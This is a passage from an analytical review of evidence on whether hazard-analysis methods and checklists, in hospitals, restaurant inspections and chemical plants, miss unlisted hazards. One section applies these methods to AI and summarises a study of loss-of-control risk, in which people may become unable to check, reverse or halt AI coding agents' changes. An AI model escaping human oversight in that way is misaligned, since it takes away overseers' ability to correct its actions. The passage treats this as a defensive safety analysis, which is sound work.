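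*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes that study and reports a further comparison of two methods. The comparison took place at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Ten staff formed two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None had used such methods before. One team used a version of FMEA adapted for healthcare (HFMEA). The other used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through each step of the work and asks questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" Both teams had the same facilitators and diagram of the service's tasks.

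| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also identified by the other team | 17 | 16 |
| Partly identified by the other team | 11 | 14 |
| Not identified by the other team | 33 | 42 |

The teams also disagreed about serious risks. The HFMEA team gave 12 risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis. The SWIFT team had no full match for any of the 12 and no match at all for seven, including recording the wrong dose. Yet all five members of the SWIFT team and four of the five in the HFMEA team said afterwards that their team had identified the most serious hazards. People who complete a structured analysis may therefore think they have covered more than they have, although we don't know what these teams would have thought after an unstructured discussion.

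Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of the next catch has marks. The SWIFT team found about 32% of the HFMEA team's risks, counting each partial match as half. If the 61 risks it found were also 32% of all the risks, the total would be 61 / 0.32, or about 190. The two teams together found roughly 110, so about 80 would remain undiscovered.

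This figure is rough. The 95% interval for the 32% runs from 22% to 43%, which alone allows a total from about 140 to 280. The calculation also assumes that the teams searched independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. But these teams shared a diagram and facilitators, and some risks are obvious to everybody. Both facts raise the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

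Earlier incident investigations and staff interviews had identified communication with other health services, especially family doctors, as a major problem, but it hardly appeared in either team's results because the diagram covered only work that the service itself controlled. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood samples.

The HFMEA team did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. But the team "parked" the topic because it didn't fit the structure of the process, and it never reached the final list. This is the closest thing to displacement in these comparisons, and it resembles how the medical students in Berlin sometimes wrote down the right disease and then settled on another. Nobody ran an unstructured workshop with similar staff, so we don't know whether such a group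 would have recorded the problem or never mentioned it.

### Checking the analyses against real incidents

Researchers can also compare an analysis with actual incidents. Shebl and colleagues (2012) did this with FMEAs that two hospital teams had carried out on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful dosing. Over three years, staff had reported 22 relevant incidents. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them (59%). Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route of administration.

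An omitted dose is a familiar risk, and someone on the two teams probably knew it could happen. A HAZOP team that applied "no" to the step "give the dose" would have found it immediately, as would an analyst using the old American military standard, which includes failure to operate when required. In this case, a short list of prompts might have helped people remember it.

Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 staff who hadn't taken part, and three consultants replied. One named failures the teams had missed, such as not checking for allergies. The list evidently didn't keep that consultant from noticing other failures, but one voluntary reply is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

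Finnish safety researcher Jouko Suokas studied the same problem in industry in a 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*. Suokas had analysts work independently on the same object, using HAZOP and a method called work safety analysis. The analyses produced a lot of useful information but had obvious omissions. Suokas partly blamed the search procedures, which were more like rules of thumb than an algorithm guaranteed to cover every case.

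Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, went on to collect descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants, and added 18 from a data bank. For HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods, they judged which of the contributing factors an analysis of the whole plant would have identified. The answer was 55% overall, with large differences between the parts of the system:

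| Where the contributing factor was | Share that the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |

Maintenance errors, design errors and operators misreading the state of the process were the hardest to identify. The researchers already knew what had happened, so they probably overestimated how much an analysis would have found. The pattern is more believable than the exact percentages. It also fits the London clinic, where the biggest gaps were in communication between organisations.

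### Why low overlap isn't displacement

If one team finds a serious hazard that another team analysing the same system misses, that alone shows the second team's analysis is incomplete. The comparisons are therefore convincing evidence that a single HAZOP or FMEA cannot be relied on to find every hazard.

These comparisons can't show whether a method makes reviewers miss hazards they would otherwise have found, because none of the studies above included a team that worked without a method. The hazards found by two teams using structured methods could overlap to the same degree whether or not the methods had made them miss anything.

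Displacement might increase overlap. If a shared diagram stops two teams from looking beyond the clinic's own work, both will spend their time on the same few steps and be more likely to find the same problems. Low overlap could mean that the two methods have different blind spots, or that the people had different experience. The 2009 FMEA study gives some support to the second explanation, because the method was the same and the overlap was still small.

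No complete list of hazards exists to check the findings against, which limits all of this work. The researchers in the Bosch experiment could plant defects in the code, but nobody can do the same in a real hospital service. Incident reports are a partial substitute, but they contain only failures that have happened and that somebody reported. Capture-recapture estimates don't solve the problem either, since they don't include hazards that neither team could have found.

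Even the overlap depends on what counts as the same hazard. Two of the researchers compared the warfarin lists separately and agreed only moderately on which risks matched, and they had to add a category for partial matches. The estimated total rises from 190 to about 260 if only full matches count, and falls to about 150 if partial matches are treated as full ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule for AI failures, in which two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same concrete measure could detect or prevent both. This gives researchers a basis for comparison other than wording, though they could still disagree about how broad a measure to consider.

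### Applying the methods to AI systems

The clearest count of hazards missing from an existing list comes from radiotherapy. The Radiation Planning Assistant is software that automatically outlines the relevant parts of a patient's scan and plans the treatment. Two earlier FMEAs by experts had identified 68 and 290 failure modes in it. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models could add to these. Physicists, engineers and developers with at least three years of experience with the system each questioned a model of their choice in their own way.

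The models suggested 190 failure modes. The team rejected 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that were in neither earlier FMEA. Most were minor. The experts gave them an average risk priority number of 36, and only three exceeded 125, a threshold from one of the earlier studies. All three concerned unclear responsibility. The highest, with a score of 360, was that staff skip a manual check because they assume the software or a colleague has already done it.

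That failure is similar to one in an earlier FMEA, "necessary physics QA not performed". Nair and colleagues count it as new because it is caused by uncertainty about whose job the check is, whereas the earlier one was caused by too much trust in the software. Under the rule about shared prevention, the two would be a single failure mode if one measure, such as having a named person sign off the check, would prevent both. The most serious addition may therefore be partly a better description of an old failure.

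The 79 are still good evidence that the earlier lists left failures out, since most can't plausibly be rewordings. They don't show that those lists displaced anything. Nor do they show that the models were better than people at finding gaps, because no group of experts spent the same time looking for new failures without a model. The team may also have filtered out something useful. One suggestion it rejected was "hesitation to raise concerns or ask questions", which is vague but is the kind of management problem that Suokas and Pyy thought analysts were most likely to miss.

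Other studies have applied STPA to the companies that develop AI. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered a generic frontier developer whose AI agents write code for internal use. They examined the risk that people might become unable to check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. Their STPA started from six losses and eight hazards, including safeguards that don't match what the model can actually do.

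Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, systems-theoretic early concept analysis, to look for gaps in the safety rules that developers and legislators have published, and found about 50. For example, the documents name somebody who can expand the deployment of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. Tests of the model wouldn't reveal a gap like that. However, a company may well have unpublished rules that fill these gaps. The paper also doesn't compare the gaps with an existing list of risks, so we can't say how many are new.

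Carlucci and colleagues decided against FMEA and HAZOP, arguing that FMEA is less suited to risks that emerge from interactions and that HAZOP assumes a well-defined process with a clear design intent. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody ran the rejected methods on the same developer to see what they would miss. The braking study suggests that the difference between the methods might be smaller than expected. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards.

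*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports an earlier project that applied both FMEA and STPA to systems that generate images from text. The analyses identified known hazards, such as sexual images of people who never consented, and some that the researchers believed to be new, such as the effect of English-language word filters on how vocabulary changes. It is hard to verify that a hazard is new when the only test is whether the analysts have heard of it. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) draws on a similar comparison of FMEA and STPA and favours STPA because it takes account of context, including how a company organises its development work.

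AI also complicates the early steps of these methods. In an FMEA, analysts first write down what each component is for. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this approach fails for robots that take open-ended instructions, because nobody can list their functions in advance. A household robot with the functions "navigate" and "lift" might seem safe in both until a user asks it to move a pan of hot oil past a child. The danger comes from the request and the surroundings, which the analysts' initial description did not include.

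Analysts can respond by adding more categories. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to failures in data, tools, human organisation and governance, and for groups of AI agents it adds communication failures and "emergent collective behavior". This weakens the objection that FMEA ignores interactions, since the analyst now has a row for them. But like the catch-all line in the military standard, an entry for emergent behaviour gives the analyst little help in thinking of failures.

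Changing the system boundary can help more. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that people who use language models for hazard analysis study an aircraft or an infusion pump, but never the tool itself. Its researchers ran STPA on the class of such tools and found hazards that an analysis of the aircraft would miss, such as a tool emailing its report before validation errors are resolved. They found these new hazards by drawing a different system diagram while keeping the same method.

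There is still little evidence of this kind. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), existing studies outside traditional safety-critical fields such as self-driving cars mostly discuss how hazard analysis could apply to machine learning, without applying it.

### Whether guide words escape the problem

A defender of HAZOP can object that guide words are open prompts and shouldn't be judged as a failure list. A team that applies "reverse" may think of a hazard that no engineer has seen before. If the team misses a hazard, the fault lies in its knowledge or imagination, and a longer list of words wouldn't necessarily have helped. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues similarly trace some of the remaining difficulties with HAZOP and FMEA to the quality of human imagination in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*.

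HAZOP's seven guide words are a good answer to the charge of omission. We can name a weakness that CWE lacks, but we can't name a deviation that the guide words exclude, because "other than" alone could lead almost anywhere. However, such a broad phrase resembles the catch-all category on the fault tree for a car that won't start, which people consistently underused. Primatech's *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, which summarises a 2015 critique by Paul Baybutt, lists the limitations of guide words among the method's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of considering several deviations at once. It also warns that the apparent structure of a HAZOP can give a "deceptive sense of security".

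The defence is less convincing about displacement, because HAZOP guide words take time even when they don't suggest answers. Applying seven words to three properties in 40 sections of a plant produces 840 questions, or 42 hours of meetings at three minutes each. Many combinations are meaningless and take only a moment, but the team still spends most of its attention on single deviations in single sections and may have little left for other hazards.

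No study described here tests the defence directly. The warfarin comparison comes closest, since SWIFT relies on open what-if questions. The SWIFT team identified about 30 risks an hour and the HFMEA team about 13, though the HFMEA team also had to score its risks and decide which needed further analysis. Even with open questions, the SWIFT team didn't go beyond the shared diagram, and it never recorded the problem of patients' understanding, which the HFMEA team had at least discussed.

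The best support for the defence of guide words comes from software, where Porter and colleagues found that students who searched requirements documents using a procedure for one class of fault were no worse at finding other faults. Those procedures weren't guide words, though, and a requirements document is much easier to search than a chemical plant. To test guide words directly, researchers would need to have one team carry out a HAZOP, a second use a list of known hazards and a third use only the drawings. The teams would need equal time, and some planted hazards would have to be ones that neither the guide words nor the list would suggest.

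## Checklists in use in operating theatres and restaurant inspections

Surgeons and restaurant inspectors can use the same checklist several times a day, whereas an engineering team may analyse a plant only once. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of operations or inspections from before and after a checklist was introduced. Nobody has a complete list of the risks in a real operation or kitchen, so researchers have to count harm to patients or violations recorded on a form.

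### Three pauses in an operation

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the three pauses in the WHO checklist. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm aloud, among other things, that they have the right patient, that a pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is working, and that everyone knows about any allergies. Just before the incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms that the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour or doesn't need them. Before the patient leaves, a nurse reviews the needle, sponge and instrument counts and the label on any specimen.

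The team can check most of these items in seconds. The main exception is the open prompt at the second pause, when the team reviews "anticipated critical events". The review covers the surgeon's and anaesthetist's concerns, the likely length of the operation, the expected blood loss and any problems with sterility or equipment. A surgeon could use the prompt to raise a danger that the checklist's designers never considered, but could also complete the item by saying "nothing unusual".

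### Three studies with different answers

Haynes and colleagues studied eight hospitals in cities as different as Toronto and Ifakara, Tanzania. They compared patients treated before each hospital introduced the checklist with patients treated afterwards, but had no control hospitals.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) also made a before-and-after comparison in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, but theirs covered 101 hospitals and used the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

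In *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) used a stepped design in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one after another, in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison for those that had begun.

| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 4,475 |
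| Complications without the checklist | 11.0% | 3.86% | 19.9% |
| Complications with it | 7.0% | 3.82% | 11.5% |
| Deaths without the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% | 1.6% |
| Deaths with it | 0.8% | 0.65% | 1.0% |

Both falls in the first column are statistically significant, but neither of the falls in Ontario is. In Norway, the fall in complications is significant, but the overall fall in deaths isn't.

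In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of a complication ran from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 3%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain why Ontario did not see the 36% drop found in the eight hospitals.

Baseline risk explains part of the gap. One of the eight hospitals started with by far the highest complication rate, 21.4%, and finished at 5.5%. Its staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of the patients who needed them before the checklist and to 96% afterwards. This hospital treated 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for more than a third of the overall fall in complications and more than half of the fall in wound infections. Complications in the other seven still fell substantially, from about 10.0% to 7.1%, and the overall result stayed significant when Haynes and colleagues left out any single hospital.

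Wealth doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, though. Complications fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in the four hospitals in high-income countries, and Norway is richer than Canada. Surgery in Norway is also unlikely to have been five times as dangerous as in Ontario. More likely, the researchers counted different things. Haynes and colleagues had a trained data collector at each hospital who followed patients until they went home, for up to 30 days, whereas the Ontario researchers relied on administrative health records. If those records omit many complications, the Ontario study could have missed an improvement. The records are less likely to omit deaths, and the Ontario figures are compatible with a reduction of up to 20% in the odds of death.

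Differences in compliance may also explain why the results differ. Ontario's hospitals self-reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a team can tick the boxes without having the conversation. The Norwegian researchers excluded the 25.6% of operations in which the team should have used the checklist but didn't comply with it, according to *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies by De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016). If teams skip the checklist when an operation is already going badly, excluding those operations makes the checklist look more effective than it is.

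If the excluded patients had complications at the old rate of 19.9%, the rate for everyone who should have had the checklist would be 0.744 × 11.5% + 0.256 × 19.9%, or about 13.7%, still well below 19.9%. About 44% of the excluded patients would need to have had complications to cancel the benefit completely. The exclusions therefore probably exaggerated the benefit but did not account for all of it. De Jager and colleagues also found that the groups differed in their mix of specialties and that patients in the checklist group were more likely to have emergency surgery, which should have made the checklist look less effective.

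Besides the checklist, staff at the hospitals in the first study got lectures and data on their own shortcomings, and three of the hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics. Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018), in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, add that the hospitals had applied to take part, so their managers may already have been trying to improve safety. A hospital that adopts the checklist because a ministry expects it to may get only the checklist.

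### Which part of the checklist helped

Haynes and colleagues measured six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics and counting sponges. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterwards. The gain was in steps listed on the checklist, and those steps plausibly prevented harm, especially infections.

The results from one hospital in a high-income country don't fit this explanation. Its teams completed all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards, but complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The hospital had no formal team briefing before the checklist, so the briefing was one of the few clear changes. Perhaps the open question about critical events brought out problems that would otherwise have surprised the team. The fall could also be due to a general improvement at that hospital, or partly to chance.

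Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how often teams held the briefings or what anyone said in them, so the part of the checklist most relevant to unlisted failures has the least data. A study that recorded which concerns teams raised, and whether any later mattered, would be more useful here than another count of completed items.

### What total harm says about unlisted causes

Counts of deaths and complications include harm from every cause, whether or not it is on the checklist. If a checklist made teams much worse at noticing unlisted dangers, some of the resulting harm should appear in those counts, so a net fall in deaths and complications limits how large that harm can be.

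After the eight hospitals introduced the checklist, 7.0% of patients had a major complication, so at most 7.0% had one from an unlisted cause. If 5% had such a complication beforehand, the rate could have risen by at most 2 percentage points, and a rise that large would require the checklist to have eliminated every complication from a listed cause. If only 2% had one beforehand, the rate could have more than tripled without contradicting the totals.

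The checklist directly addresses wound infections through its item on antibiotics. The share of patients who had only other complications fell by a quarter, from 4.8% to 3.6%. Any rise in unlisted harm outside infections would have to be hidden within that overall fall. This is mildly reassuring, but other checklist items address some of these complications, such as heavy bleeding.

Of the complications reported separately, pneumonia is the closest to one that the checklist leaves out. Its rate went from 1.1% to 1.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while infections and repeat operations fell. Pneumonia is an imperfect example because the checklist includes the risk that the patient will inhale stomach contents, which can cause it. In Norway, according to De Jager and colleagues, pneumonia fell significantly.

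De Jager and colleagues also describe a trial in India by Chaudhary and colleagues, who randomly assigned 700 patients to operations with or without the checklist. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems fell, but total complications did not change. Nor did the rates of sepsis or of respiratory, kidney and heart complications, which might have risen to offset those falls if there had been displacement. With only 700 patients, the trial may have been too small to detect a change in the total.

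These limits all assume that the checklist caused the whole difference between the groups. If the eight hospitals were improving anyway, the checklist could have caused more harm from unlisted dangers than the calculation allows. Harm is also only loosely related to what a team notices. A surgeon may overlook an unlisted danger that never injures anyone, or notice one and be unable to prevent it.

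### Simulated crises

In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Arriaga, Bader and colleagues tested checklists for emergencies during surgery, such as cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction. Seventeen operating teams worked through 106 simulated crises, with each team using checklists for some and relying on memory for the others. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

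This trial is among the clearest demonstrations that checklists help professionals with the items they list. It had random assignment and an unaided control, and without checklists, experienced people forgot almost a quarter of the steps under pressure. However, every crisis had a matching checklist, so the trial couldn't measure how a team copes with an emergency that has none.

The researchers could have tested that by adding one crisis that had no checklist of its own but whose symptoms resembled those of a crisis on the list. A team might follow the closest checklist and lose minutes on the wrong treatment, just as medical students given an unhelpful list of diseases sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis. It might also quickly notice that the checklist didn't fit. Lost minutes could matter more in an operating theatre than in most safety reviews, where there is time to start again.

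### False security and bad briefings

Rydenfält, Ek and Larsson (2014), in *Safety checklist compliance and a false sense of safety*, warn that a checklist can make people feel safer than they are. If a team reads out the items without checking them, it may rely on a safeguard that isn't working. This argument explains how checklists can fail, but it doesn't show how often teams relax in this way or whether they miss more as a result.

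In *Paradoxical effects of interprofessional briefings on OR team performance*, Whyte and colleagues (2008) observed surgical teams and found that some briefings had the opposite of their intended effect. These briefings hid gaps in what people knew, disrupted communication that had been working well, created tension, or reinforced the divisions between professions.

A briefing can hide gaps in what team members know, which is worrying for anyone who relies on open prompts to catch unlisted problems. A junior nurse who doesn't know that the surgeon plans an unusual technique might ask about it if there had been no briefing. After a briefing in which everyone nodded, the nurse may be less likely to ask, because doing so means admitting to not having followed. The observations show that briefings can go wrong, but not whether teams miss more with briefings than without them. The outcome studies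 suggest that any such harm is usually smaller than the benefit.

People who want checklists in other fields often cite aviation as well as surgery. Ho and colleagues searched all fields for quantitative studies of how checklists affect outcomes and found 79: 68 in healthcare, 10 in software and one in scuba diving. They found no published results for aviation. Pilots' checklists may still work, but confidence in them comes from long use rather than measurement.

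### Half a list in Seattle

Restaurant inspectors look for problems in a kitchen, which is much closer to a safety reviewer's job than surgery is. In 2005, the health department for Seattle and King County changed its inspection form in a way that created an accidental experiment, which Ho and colleagues analysed.

The form had about 50 items, roughly half "red", meaning critical, and the rest "blue". Inspectors had previously written down whatever violations they saw. The new form made them mark every red item "IN" or "OUT" of compliance, but they still recorded blue items only when they saw a violation. Many of the rules changed at the same time, so Ho and colleagues went through the old and new codes with department staff and kept only the 15 items they judged identical in substance. They compared 95,087 inspections by the same 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009.

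| Items | Inspections citing the average item, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Five red items, which moved to the checklist | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Nine blue items, which stayed off it | 4.4% | 4.2% |
| One item that changed from blue to red | 7.5% | 11.0% |

Inspectors didn't cite the red items more often once they had to record an answer for each one, although they had plenty of room to improve. The department's inspectors recorded hand-washing violations in 3% of inspections, while inspectors from the federal Food and Drug Administration observed them in 76% of theirs.

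The blue items are the relevant ones for displacement because the new checklist left them out. Citations for them fell from 4.4% to 4.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the statistical model, the odds of a citation fell by about 6% for the blue items that the new form didn't merge with others, with a 95% interval from an 18% fall to an 8% rise. Ho and colleagues also found no significant change in any individual blue item.

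This is one of the few results from real work that separate items on a checklist from items off it, and it shows no displacement. It offers only limited reassurance, for two reasons. The blue items were still printed on the form, so an inspector who looked down the page would see them. And the checklist didn't measurably improve detection of the red items, which suggests that it hardly changed where inspectors looked and so couldn't have displaced much attention from the blue ones.

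The one item that moved from blue to red concerned food workers' training cards. The requirement stayed the same, but the item moved from near the end of the form to second place. Inspectors then began to cite it much more often, which Ho and colleagues attribute to its greater prominence. That seems likely, but a single item can't confirm it, since the item was also added to the checklist. They point out that the increase may have made inspections worse, because the evidence that such training improves hygiene is mixed. Checking training cards also leaves inspectors less time for other things, such as hand-washing.

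### A thousand reminders in Florida

Florida's restaurant inspectors had used a two-page paper form with 55 categories of violation. In late 2003, the state began giving them handheld computers that divided the categories into about 1,000 specific violations and explained each one. Category 22, for example, covers whether surfaces that touch food are clean, and the device listed eight violations under it, including unwrapped cutlery laid out before customers arrive.

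Inspectors may record more violations with a new tool because it helps them see more or because the kitchens are dirtier. Jin and Lee (2013), in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, separated these explanations by looking at the first time an inspector used the device at a given restaurant. The owner presumably didn't expect it, so the kitchen should have been about as clean as at the last paper inspection. In 290,179 inspections, they found that first use raised the number of recorded violations by about 11%, or just under one extra violation per visit. The number then fell by around 5% with each further use, which Jin and Lee interpret mainly as restaurants cleaning up because they expected closer scrutiny.

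The increase depended strongly on how many specific violations the device listed under a category:

| Specific violations in the category | Increase at first use |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | 18% |
| 10 to 19 | 9% |
| Fewer than 10 | 3% (could be chance) |

Jin and Lee conclude that the device reminded inspectors of details they would otherwise have overlooked. This is plausible, since a broad heading on a paper form does little to remind an inspector of the 20 or more separate possibilities it covers. But part of the increase may have come from inspectors recording problems differently rather than noticing more of them. One inspection in the data has 111 violations, twice the number of categories, so a single category could evidently count more than once. An inspector who saw two problems with the same surface may have marked one bubble on paper and selected two entries on the device.

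The records contain only violations from the state's own categories, so we can't tell whether inspectors with the device became worse at noticing anything else. If the long menus had drawn attention away from the rest of the kitchen, detection in categories with few entries should have dropped. It rose slightly, and the 95% interval makes a loss of more than about 1% unlikely. This is only weak evidence about unlisted problems, because the small categories were still on the device and inspectors saw their headings even when they scrolled past them.

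Jin and Lee also looked at outbreaks of food poisoning, which can have causes that no list includes. In a typical 15-day period, 4.5% of Florida's counties had an outbreak linked to a restaurant. Moving entirely from paper to the device was associated with a drop of 1.2 percentage points in that share. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so it is weak evidence of a net benefit. Inspectors also visited fewer restaurants while getting used to the device in 2004, and they missed any violations at the restaurants they didn't visit.

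### Why Florida's list seemed to work better

The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. Ho and colleagues found no effect, but the 95% interval in their main model ranges from about a 14% fall to about a 14% rise in the odds of citing a red item, which is wide enough to include an improvement as large as Florida's 11%.

Seattle asked inspectors to answer for items they already knew, in the same words as before, while Florida gave its inspectors new detail about what each category could include. A reminder of "food in good condition" may add nothing for experienced inspectors, but a reminder of a specific violation they had half forgotten can prompt them to look again. Similarly, in the software experiment, a checklist question about strong algorithms didn't help developers who believed MD5 was strong. The Florida device also let inspectors look up a restaurant's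 earlier reports, which probably helped them decide where to start.

In the laboratory, people searching for pictures missed fewer targets when they had to click "yes" or "no" for each one. The inspectors in Seattle also had to answer, but without any visible benefit, possibly because looking again was easier in the laboratory. The software there kept the display on the screen until people had finished clicking, but an inspector can mark a column of items "IN" at the end of a visit without going back to check the refrigerator.

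Timing may also explain some of the difference. Jin and Lee measured the first visit with the device, before restaurants could respond, and estimated that the extra detections had nearly disappeared from the totals after 2006. Ho and colleagues compared several years before the change with several years after it. Seattle had stopped routine inspections for almost six months to train its staff on the new rules, so restaurants may have had time to prepare. If inspectors became better at finding violations while kitchens became cleaner, the citation rate could have stayed level. However, Ho and colleagues saw no jump in red citations when inspections resumed. A temporary gain in detection should have produced one unless restaurants had already adjusted.

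Ho and colleagues suggest a better experiment for departments with electronic forms, which is to add items to the checklist in a random order. If inspectors cited the items not yet added less often as the list grew, that would be evidence of displacement. The experiment would work best if a second inspector, without the list, visited a sample of the same kitchens on the same day, so that the department could tell a missed violation from a clean kitchen.

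## Accident and vulnerability records of failures that were on no list

Accident investigators and security researchers can record any failure, including ones that nobody had listed, whereas restaurant inspection records contain only the violations named on the form. Accident and vulnerability records can therefore help us estimate *s*, the share of failures that a list covers, which is an input to the break-even formula.

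### Chemicals outside the official lists

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) report *Reactives Hazard Investigation* (2002) covers accidents in which a chemical reaction got out of control. Investigators searched more than 40 sources and found 167 serious incidents in US industry between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people.

The investigators checked the chemicals involved against two federal lists, one kept by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to protect workers and one kept by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect the public and the environment. A plant that holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must analyse the process for hazards and run a safety programme.

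| Chemicals in the 167 incidents | OSHA | EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 30% | 20% |
| Not covered | 50% | 60% |
| Impossible to tell | 20% | 20% |

The 30% includes flammable substances, which OSHA's rule covers as a class without naming each one.

OSHA chose its reactive chemicals from a 1975 guide by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), listing those rated 3 or 4 on the guide's instability scale of 0 to 4. But NFPA intended the ratings for emergency crews, and they mostly describe how unstable a chemical is by itself. Only about 10% of the incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4, while nearly 60% involved one that NFPA had rated 0 or hadn't rated at all. EPA listed no chemicals for their reactivity because it couldn't find a sound technical criterion for choosing them.

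An accident at a leather company in Michigan in 1999 shows why a longer list might not have helped much. A truck driver arrived with a load of sodium hydrosulfide. The shift supervisor had only ever received ferrous sulfate on that shift, assumed this was another load of it, and sent the driver to the ferrous sulfate tank. The two chemicals reacted to form hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver. Neither of the two chemicals was on OSHA's list, but the danger came from combining them. The 325 chemicals in NFPA's guide can form 52,650 pairs, and industry uses far more than 325 chemicals. Incompatible chemicals accounted for 36% of the incidents.

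Labor unions had asked OSHA to add the chemicals rated 1 and 2 as well. CSB found that even this would have covered fewer than half of the incidents.

In more than 90% of these incidents, the hazard was already described in publicly available literature. CSB had information about causes for 37 incidents, and only one of those involved a previously unknown hazard. So *s* depends heavily on which list we mean. It might be 30% for OSHA's list and over 90% for everything ever published, but no reviewer can read all of that. The 90% figure also reflects hindsight, since the investigators knew which reaction to look up.

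Listing a chemical doesn't guarantee that a company will handle it safely. Hydroxylamine was on OSHA's list when it exploded at Concept Sciences in Pennsylvania in 1999 and killed five people. The company knew about the hazard but hadn't evaluated it adequately.

### Unlisted and unreviewed

OSHA's and EPA's lists differ from the checklists in the experiments because they help determine which plants must carry out a hazard analysis. If a chemical isn't listed, its hazards may go unexamined because nobody has to do a review. This could be more harmful than displacement, but it has a different cause and remedy. CSB's figures can't show whether engineers who did carry out a review became worse at noticing unlisted reactions.

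In 2020, a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a West Virginia company that was removing water from a chlorine compound. The compound was on neither federal list, but the company had chosen to do a hazard analysis. The analysis produced an instruction to check whether the dryer's pressure relief valve was large enough for a self-sustaining decomposition, which is roughly the reaction that later occurred.

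CSB found that two employees discussed the valve and signed off on the check without doing a new calculation. The company believed its process couldn't get hot enough for the compound to decompose. The dryer had a 3-inch valve, but CSB estimated that it would probably have needed a 30-inch relief opening. An opening that large would have been impractical on this dryer, so a proper calculation would probably have led the company to choose different equipment.

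The team raised the right hazard even though the compound wasn't on the official lists. The mistake came later, when someone had to decide whether to take that hazard seriously.

### What regulators did about the gap

In 2002, the CSB recommended that both agencies extend their rules to dangerous combinations of chemicals and to the conditions inside a process. Industry groups had opposed an earlier proposal to expand OSHA's rule, arguing that it would be expensive, especially for small businesses, and bring little benefit.

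The State of New Jersey (2003) added reactive substances to its own accident prevention rules the following year. According to EHS Today's *Reactive Chemical Hazards*, the state included both NFPA's highest-rated chemicals and groups of chemicals that can react strongly when mixed. The groups partly solve the problem of listing hazardous pairs, because one entry can cover many combinations that nobody has listed individually.

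Federal regulators moved much more slowly. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* tracks a smaller request, for OSHA to record reactive incidents in a way that would reveal trends. OSHA declined in 2003, asked the public in 2013 for information about possible rule changes, and began collecting the data in 2014. CSB closed the recommendation in 2021.

The gap in the rules remains 24 years after a federal agency documented it. Orr & Reno's *OSHA Regulatory Agenda 2026* lists OSHA's revision of its process safety rule as a long-term action, meaning the agency expects to take no new step within 12 months. In May, CSB (2026) again urged EPA to act on the still-open 2002 recommendation. EPA was then proposing to withdraw or weaken many of the safety requirements it had adopted in 2024.

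### Accidents the site's analysis had ruled out

European companies that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals have to write safety reports on what could go wrong at each site. In 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded in a warehouse at a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, killing 30 people and causing €1.5 billion of damage. The worst case in the factory's safety reports for that kind of storage was a fire. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a cloud of petrol vapour exploded and caused about £1 billion of damage, though nobody died. The worst case analysts had identified there was a pool of burning petrol.

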